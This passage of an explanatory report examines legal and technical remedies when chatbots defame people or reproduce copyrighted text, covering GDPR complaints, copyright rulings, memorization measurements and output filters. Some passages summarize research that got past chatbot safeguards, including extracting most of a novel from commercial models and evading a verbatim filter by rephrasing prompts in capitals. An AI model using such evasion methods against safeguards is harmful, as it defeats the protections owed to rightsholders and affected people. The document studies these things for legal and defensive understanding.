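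In its complaint, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate answers about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine. The fine-tuning request fits the EDPB's position better than that of the Hamburg authority, HmbBfDI. HmbBfDI holds that the accuracy principle does not apply to a language model itself, although Holmen could still demand accurate answers from ChatGPT.

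Neither complaint has produced a decision. Both are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because OpenAI has its European office in Dublin and the GDPR usually gives the lead to the authority where a company has its main EU establishment. In Holmen's case, noyb had tried to prevent this by arguing that the Irish office was mainly a sales operation and that the real decisions were made in San Francisco. But noyb's case page lists the DPC as the lead authority by June 2025, and it showed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Schrems complaint reached a DPC complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's list of AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, showed the complaint still open in October 2026.

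The one large fine in this area was the €15 million that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in November 2024, over the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), published the next day, notes that the court had not yet released its reasons and that the authority might appeal. No other European authority had by then issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. Regulators have achieved more by applying pressure. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, introduced age checks and let people opt out of having their data used for training.

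The law may also change. noyb, which opposes the idea, reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of individuals' rights. Such a rule would probably hurt the carpenter more than the physiotherapist, because his objection depends on a balance of interests, while her complaint depends on accuracy.

### What a provider offers in reply

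People can use a form to ask OpenAI to remove their personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes the form as a way to limit the damage, but says it will not solve the underlying problem of invented claims. A Dutch case shows in more detail what OpenAI can do once it receives a request.

In June 2023 a Dutch resident asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used to train its models. They were unhappy with the response and complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports that in November 2024 OpenAI said its training data does not link information to particular identities and has no index of people like a search engine's. OpenAI said it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email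 address, but that this would not find every passage about a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The complainant did not reply to the DPC's last letter, so the DPC treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn, nearly two years after the original request. The DPC therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's answer was good enough.

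The same answer would do little for the physiotherapist. The blogger's post contains her name and perhaps her town, but probably not her email address. A name search might find the post, along with pages about other people who share her name, but it could not find a claim the model had synthesized. If the provider only filtered future training data, it would still be running the current model. Her most useful evidence is the prompt and the chatbot's reply, because the provider can use them to test for the problem.

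A company's delete button may not remove all of a user's data. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited the long-term memory that commercial AI agents use to keep facts about their own users between conversations. Some information, including sensitive details, still leaked after users had deleted it. The agents' memory pages and their answers to general questions also left out about 20% of what was stored, on average, so users could not know everything they might want to delete. These memories are easier to delete than what a model has learned in training, because they are stored outside its parameters and belong to an identified account. The result is therefore not encouraging for the carpenter, although the audit did not measure how providers treat complaints from people who appear in other users' answers.

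### How a request gets lost between companies

So far the physiotherapist has dealt with one company. Suppose instead that her patient used a chatbot from a small health company that helps people find clinics. This company, the deployer, fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own data. The model's developer had bought web text from a data supplier that included the blogger's post. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single company in such a chain fully understands how the whole system works.

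If she writes to the data supplier, it can delete the post from its dataset but cannot change the model. If she writes to the developer, it can search its training data, but that search cannot show what the model has retained or might invent. So, as Graßhoff and colleagues stress, the developer has to examine the model itself. The most mature method is to plant made-up information in the training data and test whether the trained model leaks it. This measures a model's general tendency to leak and may reveal little about one physiotherapist. The health company cannot use this method, because it did not train the original model. It can filter its own chatbot, but this would not affect other products built on the same model.

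Any of these companies might also reply that it cannot find her in the model. Article 12(2) lets a controller decline a request if it can show that it is unable to identify the person, and Article 11 does not require it to collect extra data to do so. CNIL accepts that controllers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model today. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that reading these provisions broadly would create a loophole. The argument would be weak in her case, because Article 11 also lets people supply the extra information themselves, and she can send the company a prompt that makes the chatbot name her.

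Suppose the developer accepts her request and produces a corrected model. Its duty to tell other companies depends on how it distributes the model:

| How the developer offers the model | What it must do after a request |
|---|---|
| Only as an online service | Update its own copy |
| To chosen business customers | Inform them, unless this is impossible or disproportionate (Article 19); CNIL also expects it to send them the new version |
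| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request (Article 17(2)) |

Graßhoff and colleagues find that rectification carries no duty comparable to Article 17(2) when a model is available for public download. The physiotherapist might therefore do better to ask for the false claim to be erased rather than corrected. Even a conscientious developer would struggle to reach everyone who has the model. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and companies in these supply chains typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

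The health company might hear about the new version and install it. It would then have to repeat its fine-tuning, because its chatbot runs on an altered copy of the old model. If it had passed that copy to a chain of clinics, the clinics' chatbots could keep making the accusation, and the developer might not know those chatbots exist.

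## Copyright complaints about what a model reproduces

The physiotherapist's quickest remedy against the blogger was her copyright notice about the portrait. Suppose she has also written a guide to back exercises, and a chatbot reproduces two pages of it word for word when a patient asks about sciatica. If a user had uploaded those pages to a website, she could send the host a notice with the URL, but here the provider's own model produced the text.

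Her claim would cover only her wording. Copyright does not protect facts or methods, so the chatbot may describe the same exercises in other words.

### Whether the user's prompt directs the answer

Section 512 shields a host from claims over material it stores "at the direction of a user". A chatbot's answer fits that description badly, because the user only asked a question and the provider's model composed the answer on the provider's servers. The statute also denies protection to a host that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. A company that charges for a chatbot and decides how to train and filter its model may struggle to deny that it has that control.

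The provider can reply that the prompt directs the output. When a customer photocopies a novel in a copy shop, the customer makes the copy, even though the shop owns the machine. In a law journal note on AI and copyright, Anderson similarly thinks that developers probably lack the volition that direct infringement requires. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for chapter one of the guide directs the result as much as someone who uploads a scan of it. If the user then publishes the chat through a share link, the provider really is storing it at the user's direction.

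This argument works for a user who wants a copy of the book, but it is much weaker for the patient, who asked about back pain and may never have heard of the guide. Even if a court accepted it in both cases, section 512 would require the provider to take down only the stored chat, and the model could reproduce the same pages for the next patient.

Publishers have also sued under section 1202(b)(1) of the DMCA, which restricts removing author names, titles and copyright notices from works. Mass Law Blog reports that in November 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed such a claim against OpenAI by the publisher Raw Story, which had not alleged that ChatGPT gave anyone a copy of its work in answer to a specific question. Another federal judge in New York let a similar claim by The Intercept proceed that month. Raw Story's problem resembles Robby Starbuck's, since a publisher cannot see the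 answers other people receive in private chats.

### What a notice achieves after Cox v. Sony

If the user is the infringer, the provider can be liable only for its part in what the user did. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made one form of that liability, contributory infringement, much harder to prove.

Music companies sued Cox, an internet service provider whose subscribers had shared music illegally. They pointed to more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm and argued that Cox had kept repeat infringers online to collect their subscription fees. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The Supreme Court sided with Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted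 in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner must show that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement.

The result was unanimous, but Justice Sotomayor would have kept an older test under which materially contributing to the infringement could be enough for liability, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains.

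A company that receives a takedown notice knows about the alleged infringement, but after *Cox* that knowledge alone does not make it contributorily liable. Suppose the physiotherapist tells the provider that users are extracting her guide. A general-purpose chatbot is not tailored to infringement, so her letter would not by itself make the provider liable for what those users do. The provider would also have less reason to want a safe harbour that depends on acting on notices.

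*Cox* probably also weakens the *New York Times*'s case against Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the newspaper's contributory infringement claim proceed. According to Anderson, he accepted that a material contribution could be enough, and that the companies plausibly knew or should have known about users' infringements. Both points are hard to reconcile with the new test in *Cox*.

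Copyright owners can still sue on other grounds. A company can be vicariously liable, even without knowledge, if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and benefits financially from the infringement. It can also be directly liable if it made the copy itself. *Cox* therefore gives owners a reason to argue that the provider does the copying, an argument that requires evidence of what the model has memorized.

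### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model the words that come just before a passage and checking whether it reproduces the passage word for word. A single attempt is a poor test because the model draws tokens at random. The probability that it reproduces the passage exactly is a better measure. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated this probability throughout 200 books for 14 models.

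They took stretches of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and multiplied together the probabilities that the model assigned to each of the next 50:

*p* = Pr(*t*₁ | prompt) × Pr(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) × … × Pr(*t*₅₀ | prompt, *t*₁, …, *t*₄₉)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is roughly one exact copy in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%. To check that this threshold excluded lucky guesses, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. In one such novel, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

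The calculation needs only one pass through the model per passage. The physiotherapist would have to question a chatbot thousands of times to catch a rare accusation, but someone with an open-weight model can directly compute the probability of a page of her guide. This works because the page has fixed wording, unlike a synthesized accusation. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

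To cover a whole book, Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. They then measured the share of the book that fell inside at least one passage the model would continue exactly with a given probability. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

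| Model | Book | Share at *p* ≥ 1% | Share at *p* ≥ 10% | Share at *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

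All three models were trained on data that included a dataset containing both books, so a work's presence in the training data does not show whether a model memorized it. A model's average memorization rate does not show this either. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from that dataset, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given just the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book.

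Even for Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. The sample is not representative, because the researchers chose half of it by hand and included many popular titles. The figures also depend on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A model is probably less likely to reproduce a little-known exercise guide than *Harry Potter*, unless many websites have copied the guide.

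Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop them from reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). The most they recovered of *Harry Potter* was 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, so these figures probably understate what the models could reproduce. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed. In most of the experiments on copyrighted books, the researchers recovered 10% or less of the book. Companies have since released newer models, which may have memorized more or less and may have better safeguards.

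### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model can reproduce most of a novel, its parameter file may itself count as a copy of the novel. The copyright owner could then sue over the model even if a filter blocked every output that reproduced the text. Cooper and colleagues note that US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages per infringed work and can order the destruction of infringing copies. They consider one million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B a conservative estimate, and at that number Meta might have distributed a million infringing copies of *Harry Potter*. Fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, might still protect Meta, but it is harder to apply to a model that a company releases to the public than to one it keeps on its own servers.

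Two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the lyrics memorized in the model could be infringing copies. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages.

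In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. That left a claim that the model was an "infringing copy", which Stability had imported and distributed. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not one. She found that the parameters contained none of Getty's images, and that using infringing copies to make something does not make the product an infringing copy, according to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*.

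The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court was considering songs that ChatGPT could reproduce, whereas Smith started from a finding that Stable Diffusion contained no images. Llama 3.1 70B would resemble ChatGPT in a claim by Orwell's publisher and Stable Diffusion in a claim by Kadrey. A court that follows the evidence would have to decide the question work by work. Because the answer can differ between works, Cooper and colleagues think class actions, which require the members to share common issues, are a poor way to bring claims about memorization.

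The two courts also agreed, under different laws, that a provider cannot always blame the user. Getty won a limited trademark claim because Stable Diffusion had generated some images with Getty's watermark. Mondaq reports that Smith held Stability, rather than the user, responsible for these images because Stability had ultimate control over the training datasets.

Getty's appeal could go further than the Munich ruling. The company argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made a copy (Tobitt, 2025). At trial it had argued that [making the parameters would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in the UK]. If the court accepts that argument, an owner would not need to show that the model had memorized anything. Smith gave permission to appeal because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, and the case reached the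 Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

OpenAI has appealed too. Its appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won again in Munich, this time against the AI music company Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, the court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training its model on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose its profits from them. The judgment is not final. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, while laut.de says that question has not been finally decided. Both could be right if the court found Suno liable but left the amount to be set later.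 Unlike a takedown notice, the order applies to songs rather than specific files, so it also covers any copies the model generates in future.

### Countermeasures before a complaint

The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule on generative AI, but it is considering a case brought against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, because Gemini had used its articles in answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, proposed a test for cases where a chatbot retrieves an article and reuses it. According to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the chatbot may pass on the facts, but an answer can infringe if it reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. It also matters whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully,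 for example by getting around a paywall.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. Under the DSA, a host can generally wait for a notice and then deal with the one item it identifies. Under Szpunar's test, a provider would need working countermeasures before anyone complained, but if those measures were good enough, it could presumably escape liability for an occasional copied passage. The test concerns a special EU right for press publishers, which the physiotherapist does not have, though a court might reason similarly about her guide.

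Szpunar also thinks that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on copyrighted works. That seems to conflict with the Munich order against Suno, but the two could be consistent because rightsholders can opt out of the exception. The Court of Justice may not resolve this soon. Szpunar advised it not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he describes some of his views on such hypothetical matters as provisional.

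### Agreements and opt-outs

Some copyright owners have obtained promises about a model's future answers before a final judgment. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics in Claude's answers. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement that resolved part of their request for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models and products.

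While the lawsuit lasted, the agreement also let the publishers notify Anthropic in writing if they found that the guardrails were not working. Anthropic then had to investigate and reply in detail, stating either when and how it would fix the problem or that it did not intend to.

This procedure suits generated text better than section 512 does. The publishers can complain that a safeguard has failed without giving a URL, and Anthropic's promise carries over to its next model. But the agreement sets no fixed deadline for correcting the failure, and if Anthropic refuses, the publishers have to go back to the judge. The agreement also helps only the companies that were already suing. The physiotherapist could send Anthropic the same kind of evidence about her guide, but the agreement would not require a reply.

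Ahmed and colleagues had no such agreement when they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results in September 2025. All but xAI acknowledged the message. Ninety days later, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, possibly for unrelated reasons. The researchers' procedure still worked on some of the systems, even though the companies had received detailed expert evidence, more than most copyright owners could supply.

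OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, with a social app on 30 September 2025. At first, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in users' videos. Users soon made many videos of well-known characters, and on 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a blog post that rightsholders would get finer control over their characters, closer to the opt-in system that the app already used for people's likenesses. He warned that some videos might still get through when they should not.

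An opt-out requires the owner to act, as takedown does, but it applies in advance and covers a character rather than one file. Under an opt-in system the owner doesn't have to act, although the provider still has to recognize the character in a prompt or a video. That is feasible for a famous cartoon character with a name and a settled appearance. It is harder for the physiotherapist's guide, because a patient who asks about sciatica mentions neither her nor the title. To protect her, the provider would have to compare the chatbot's answer with the guide before showing the answer to the patient.

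## Blocking sources and filtering answers

A provider can act on a complaint without changing its model. It can stop its product from fetching a particular page, or check each answer before the user sees it.

### What dropping a page changes

Suppose a patient gives Google the physiotherapist's name and asks whether she is trustworthy. If Google responds with an AI Overview, its model first writes several related searches, a technique that Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. These might include her name with the word "reviews", and "physiotherapist insurance fraud Lyon". Google's ordinary ranking system runs these searches on its index of the web. The software picks out relevant information from the pages it retrieves, and the model uses this information to write an answer with links.

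If the model can no longer retrieve the blogger's post, it has to write from the remaining pages. The accusation may disappear if no other page makes it, but it can survive if another site has copied the post. AI Overviews often draw on several pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and collected 7,583 overviews, which cited a median of 8 pages and a maximum of 32. Almost 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The physiotherapist therefore can't count on finding every source by running the same search and reading the links below the overview.

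Dropping the page also doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model trained on the blogger's post may still produce the accusation without retrieving anything.

### Who can take a page out of AI answers

AI Overviews can show a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in Google Search with a preview. If the blogging platform deletes the post, or adds a "noindex" tag that tells search engines to leave it out, the post should eventually drop out of both ordinary results and AI answers. Google's *AI features and your website* says that its crawler may take several days to several months to revisit a page, although the site's owner can ask for an earlier visit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* (2024) described pages that had gone from web search but still appeared in AI Overviews, though Google may have fixed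 this since.

Website owners can now also withdraw from Google's AI answers while staying in ordinary search. Google began testing this control in June 2026 after working with the UK's competition authority, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The marketing firm Something Inc. reports in *Google's generative AI search control* that every site worldwide had the control by August 31, though Google's help page still describes a limited rollout. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the company stops using an excluded site's pages in AI answers, usually within a few days. AI answers can still use similar material from other sites, and the control does not affect training.

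An owner can apply the control to one section of a site, so a platform could exclude a single blog without withdrawing the others. The physiotherapist cannot use it herself and would have to persuade the platform or the blogger to apply it. A platform willing to help her could delete the post instead.

She can get the post delisted for searches on her name without their help, but Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* does not mention AI Overviews, so it is unclear whether a delisting applies to them. The patient's question includes her name, which is a good reason to treat it like a name search. But the model may also run searches without her name, such as "physiotherapist insurance fraud Lyon". Those could still return the post, and the model could connect the name in it to the patient's question.

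Google could close this gap by checking retrieved pages against its delisting records, which already pair URLs with names, whenever a user's question names someone. The CJEU's reasoning in *Google Spain* seems to apply here too, since an AI Overview about a person is at least as much of a "structured overview" as a list of links. Someone who has had a page delisted could test whether Google already does this by asking questions about themselves and checking whether the page appears among the sources, though they would need to repeat each question several times.

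The gap matters more if patients ask questions about her instead of typing only her name. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 3.4% of two-word searches, which are as long as many names, but for 55.5% of questions beginning with "is" and 47.9% of those beginning with "who". Their searches were trending topics, and about half concerned sports, so the rates for a physiotherapist in Lyon may be quite different.

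She would have to approach OpenAI separately. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI asks for links to the chats that mention her, any URLs cited in them, her reasons and proof of identity. She could supply a chat link only if the patient shared the conversation. OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence she sends and does not investigate disputed facts, which resembles the approach to search engines in C-460/20. A successful request stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT but not in search engines. OpenAI does not explain whether it does this by excluding sources, filtering answers or both.

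### How often a cited page supports the claim

Removing a cited page helps only if the claim came from it. Xu and colleagues studied how often cited pages support the claims in AI Overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
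| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Pages conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source described a flyby) |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The bottom three rows add up to 11.0%, which Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. A claim can be true without support from the pages beside it, so this is not the share of claims that were false. The researchers left out posts from Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms because they could not collect them reliably. Some of those posts may have supported the claims, so the 7.0% may be somewhat too high.

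The AI start-up Oumi found much less support when it tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews it could assess answered the question correctly, but the cited sources supported only 67% of claims, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

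Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used as a checker, and Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble ordinary searches. Oumi also checked each claim against only the passages the overview linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of each page, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could fail Oumi's test and pass theirs. The 11% from Xu and colleagues is probably the better guide to everyday searches, though neither study examined claims about private individuals.

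Better sources would not necessarily solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of the cited sites and how well they supported the claims. If an overview invents the physiotherapist's conviction while citing her own website and a directory of clinics, there is no page she would want removed, so the provider has to deal with the answer itself.

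### Fixed lists of names

An output filter is a separate program that sits between the model and the user. Zhang and colleagues list such guardrails among the technical ways to carry out the right to be forgotten. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter has to either hold the text back briefly or cut it off partway.

The simplest filter blocks any answer that contains a name on a list. It costs almost nothing to run and reliably catches the exact spelling. It typically errs by blocking harmless answers about the listed person or anyone else with the same name.

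In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Including one of the names in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced the reply "I'm unable to produce a response". An Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The filter also blocked the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

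Willison (2024) pointed out that the names caused trouble only in OpenAI's consumer apps, not in its API. The block was therefore part of ChatGPT, and any developer using the API could still have the underlying model write about these people.

The practice may have begun with Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. According to eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had given it. By late 2024, ChatGPT was blocking his name altogether. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* interprets the list of blocked names as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats, which would explain why OpenAI chose a method that was easy and certain to work. This doesn't explain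 every name, since Zittrain wrote that he had no idea why his was on the list.

Turley, who had written that ChatGPT defamed him, complained that OpenAI had dealt with the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question" (quoted by Rall, in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*). The block also affected people who had never complained. There are many David Mayers, and ChatGPT could not write about any of them until OpenAI removed that name from the list in early December. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* mentions the difficulty for teachers and software developers whose work involves common names. For example, a teacher who pasted in a class list with a David Mayer on it and asked for a seating plan would have gotten an error message.

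If OpenAI blocked the physiotherapist's name in this way, a dentist in Nantes with the same name would also disappear from ChatGPT, with no way of knowing why.

### Matching against protected text

A filter can also compare the answer with a collection of protected texts, such as the physiotherapist's exercise guide, and stop it if it shares a long enough run of words with any of them. If the limit is 50 words, the provider stores a short numerical fingerprint of every 50-word run in the guide. A 20,000-word guide has 19,951 such runs. As the answer is generated, the filter fingerprints its 50-word runs in the same way and looks for a match. The lookups are fast even for a large library. Most of the work is in obtaining the texts and keeping the collection up to date. Anthropic has already promised music publishers guardrails against reproducing song lyrics, and matching is an obvious way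 to build them.

The filter typically errs by missing near-copies. If the model changed every fiftieth word of the guide, no run of 50 words would match, although 98% of the words would be the same. A shorter limit catches more copying but also blocks ordinary language. With a limit of eight words, the filter would block any answer that told a patient to "lie on your back with your knees bent", a common phrase in exercise guides.

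Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that prevented a model from reproducing long runs of its training data exactly (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). The model still leaked the same passages in slightly altered form. Sometimes the original prompt was enough to get around the filter. When it wasn't, a small change of style, such as writing the prompt in capital letters, usually worked.

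The models in that experiment are long out of date, but near-copies remain a problem. Ahmed and colleagues extracted passages of *Harry Potter* from commercial chatbots, counting nearly exact matches as well as exact ones. Their results show that the services' safeguards as a whole failed, but don't show which filters the services used. A provider can catch more near-copies by allowing for small differences when it compares texts, although this takes more computation and makes the filter more likely to block a legitimate paraphrase.

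### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to recognize a category of text, such as instructions for making a weapon. It scores the answer, often together with the user's question, and the filter blocks the answer if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Unlike a name list or a text match, a classifier can recognize meaning in unfamiliar wording, but someone has to supply the training examples, and the provider has to run a second model on every answer.

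Published error rates mostly concern filters for dangerous technical knowledge, because companies have invested most in those. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that filters on prompts and answers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

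These figures don't carry over to defamation. A classifier can detect that an answer accuses a private person of a crime, but not whether the accusation is true. The sentence "A court convicted her of insurance fraud" reads the same either way. A provider that blocked every such sentence would protect the physiotherapist but also suppress accurate answers about convictions the public has good reason to know about.

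### Comparing claims with known falsehoods

A filter that blocks one false statement without blocking anything else needs a list of statements that the provider accepts are false. An entry might read "a court convicted this physiotherapist of insurance fraud". The filter breaks the answer into separate claims and uses a language model to check whether any of them means the same as an entry.

This is the most precise of the four filters. It is often also the most expensive, because a language model has to interpret each answer it checks. It can miss an insinuation, such as "patients may want to ask about her time in court". It can also block a denial, so a patient who asks about the rumor isn't told that it is untrue.

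The citation studies used similar technology, and their checks of it give some idea of its accuracy. Xu and colleagues had people review 100 overviews that their software had split into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the software missed 273 other facts, about 17% of the total. A filter that missed accusations at the same rate would let roughly one in six through before it compared any claims. The rate may be lower for accusations, because a criminal conviction may be harder to overlook than a detail such as a festival's ticketing service. A filter could also check the answer as a whole rather than only its separate claims.

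The comparison itself was more accurate. Two reviewers agreed with the software on 98 of 100 verdicts, including all 60 in which it had found a claim contradicted, in conflict or not addressed. By the rule of three, the error rate for those kinds of verdict could still be as high as about 5%. Oumi tested its checker by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but that sample is even smaller. Both tools checked whether a source supported a claim, which is not quite the same task as recognizing a particular falsehood.

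### A million answers

When the barred claim is rare, even a filter with low error rates can block mostly answers that don't contain it. Suppose a provider screens 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 contain the accusation against the physiotherapist. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 accusations and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 of the other 999,900 answers, so fewer than one blocked answer in 50 contained the accusation.

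The next table keeps the 95% catch rate and varies the rate of wrongful blocks. The second and third rows use Anthropic's figures for ordinary traffic. In the last row, the filter examines only answers that contain the physiotherapist's name. We assume there are 2,000 of these, including all 100 accusations.

| Answers screened | Wrongly blocked | Harmless answers blocked | Share of blocked answers that contained the claim |
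|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38% | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | about 500 | 16% |
| 2,000 that name her | 0.5% | about 10 | 91% |

Checking for the name first makes more difference than a tenfold improvement in the filter. It also saves money, since the provider runs the expensive comparison on only 0.2% of its answers. Here the name list only selects answers for that comparison and does not block them itself. It will miss an answer that misspells her name or calls her "the physiotherapist next to the station".

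Without this step, a longer list of falsehoods would soon make the service unusable. If the provider compared every answer with 1,000 entries and each comparison had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 99.3% of harmless answers would trigger at least one false alarm.

The harm from a wrongful block also depends on what the software does afterward. An error message, like the one ChatGPT gave for the name David Mayer, leaves the user without an answer. If the software has the model generate another answer instead, most of the ten patients in the last row would notice only a short delay.

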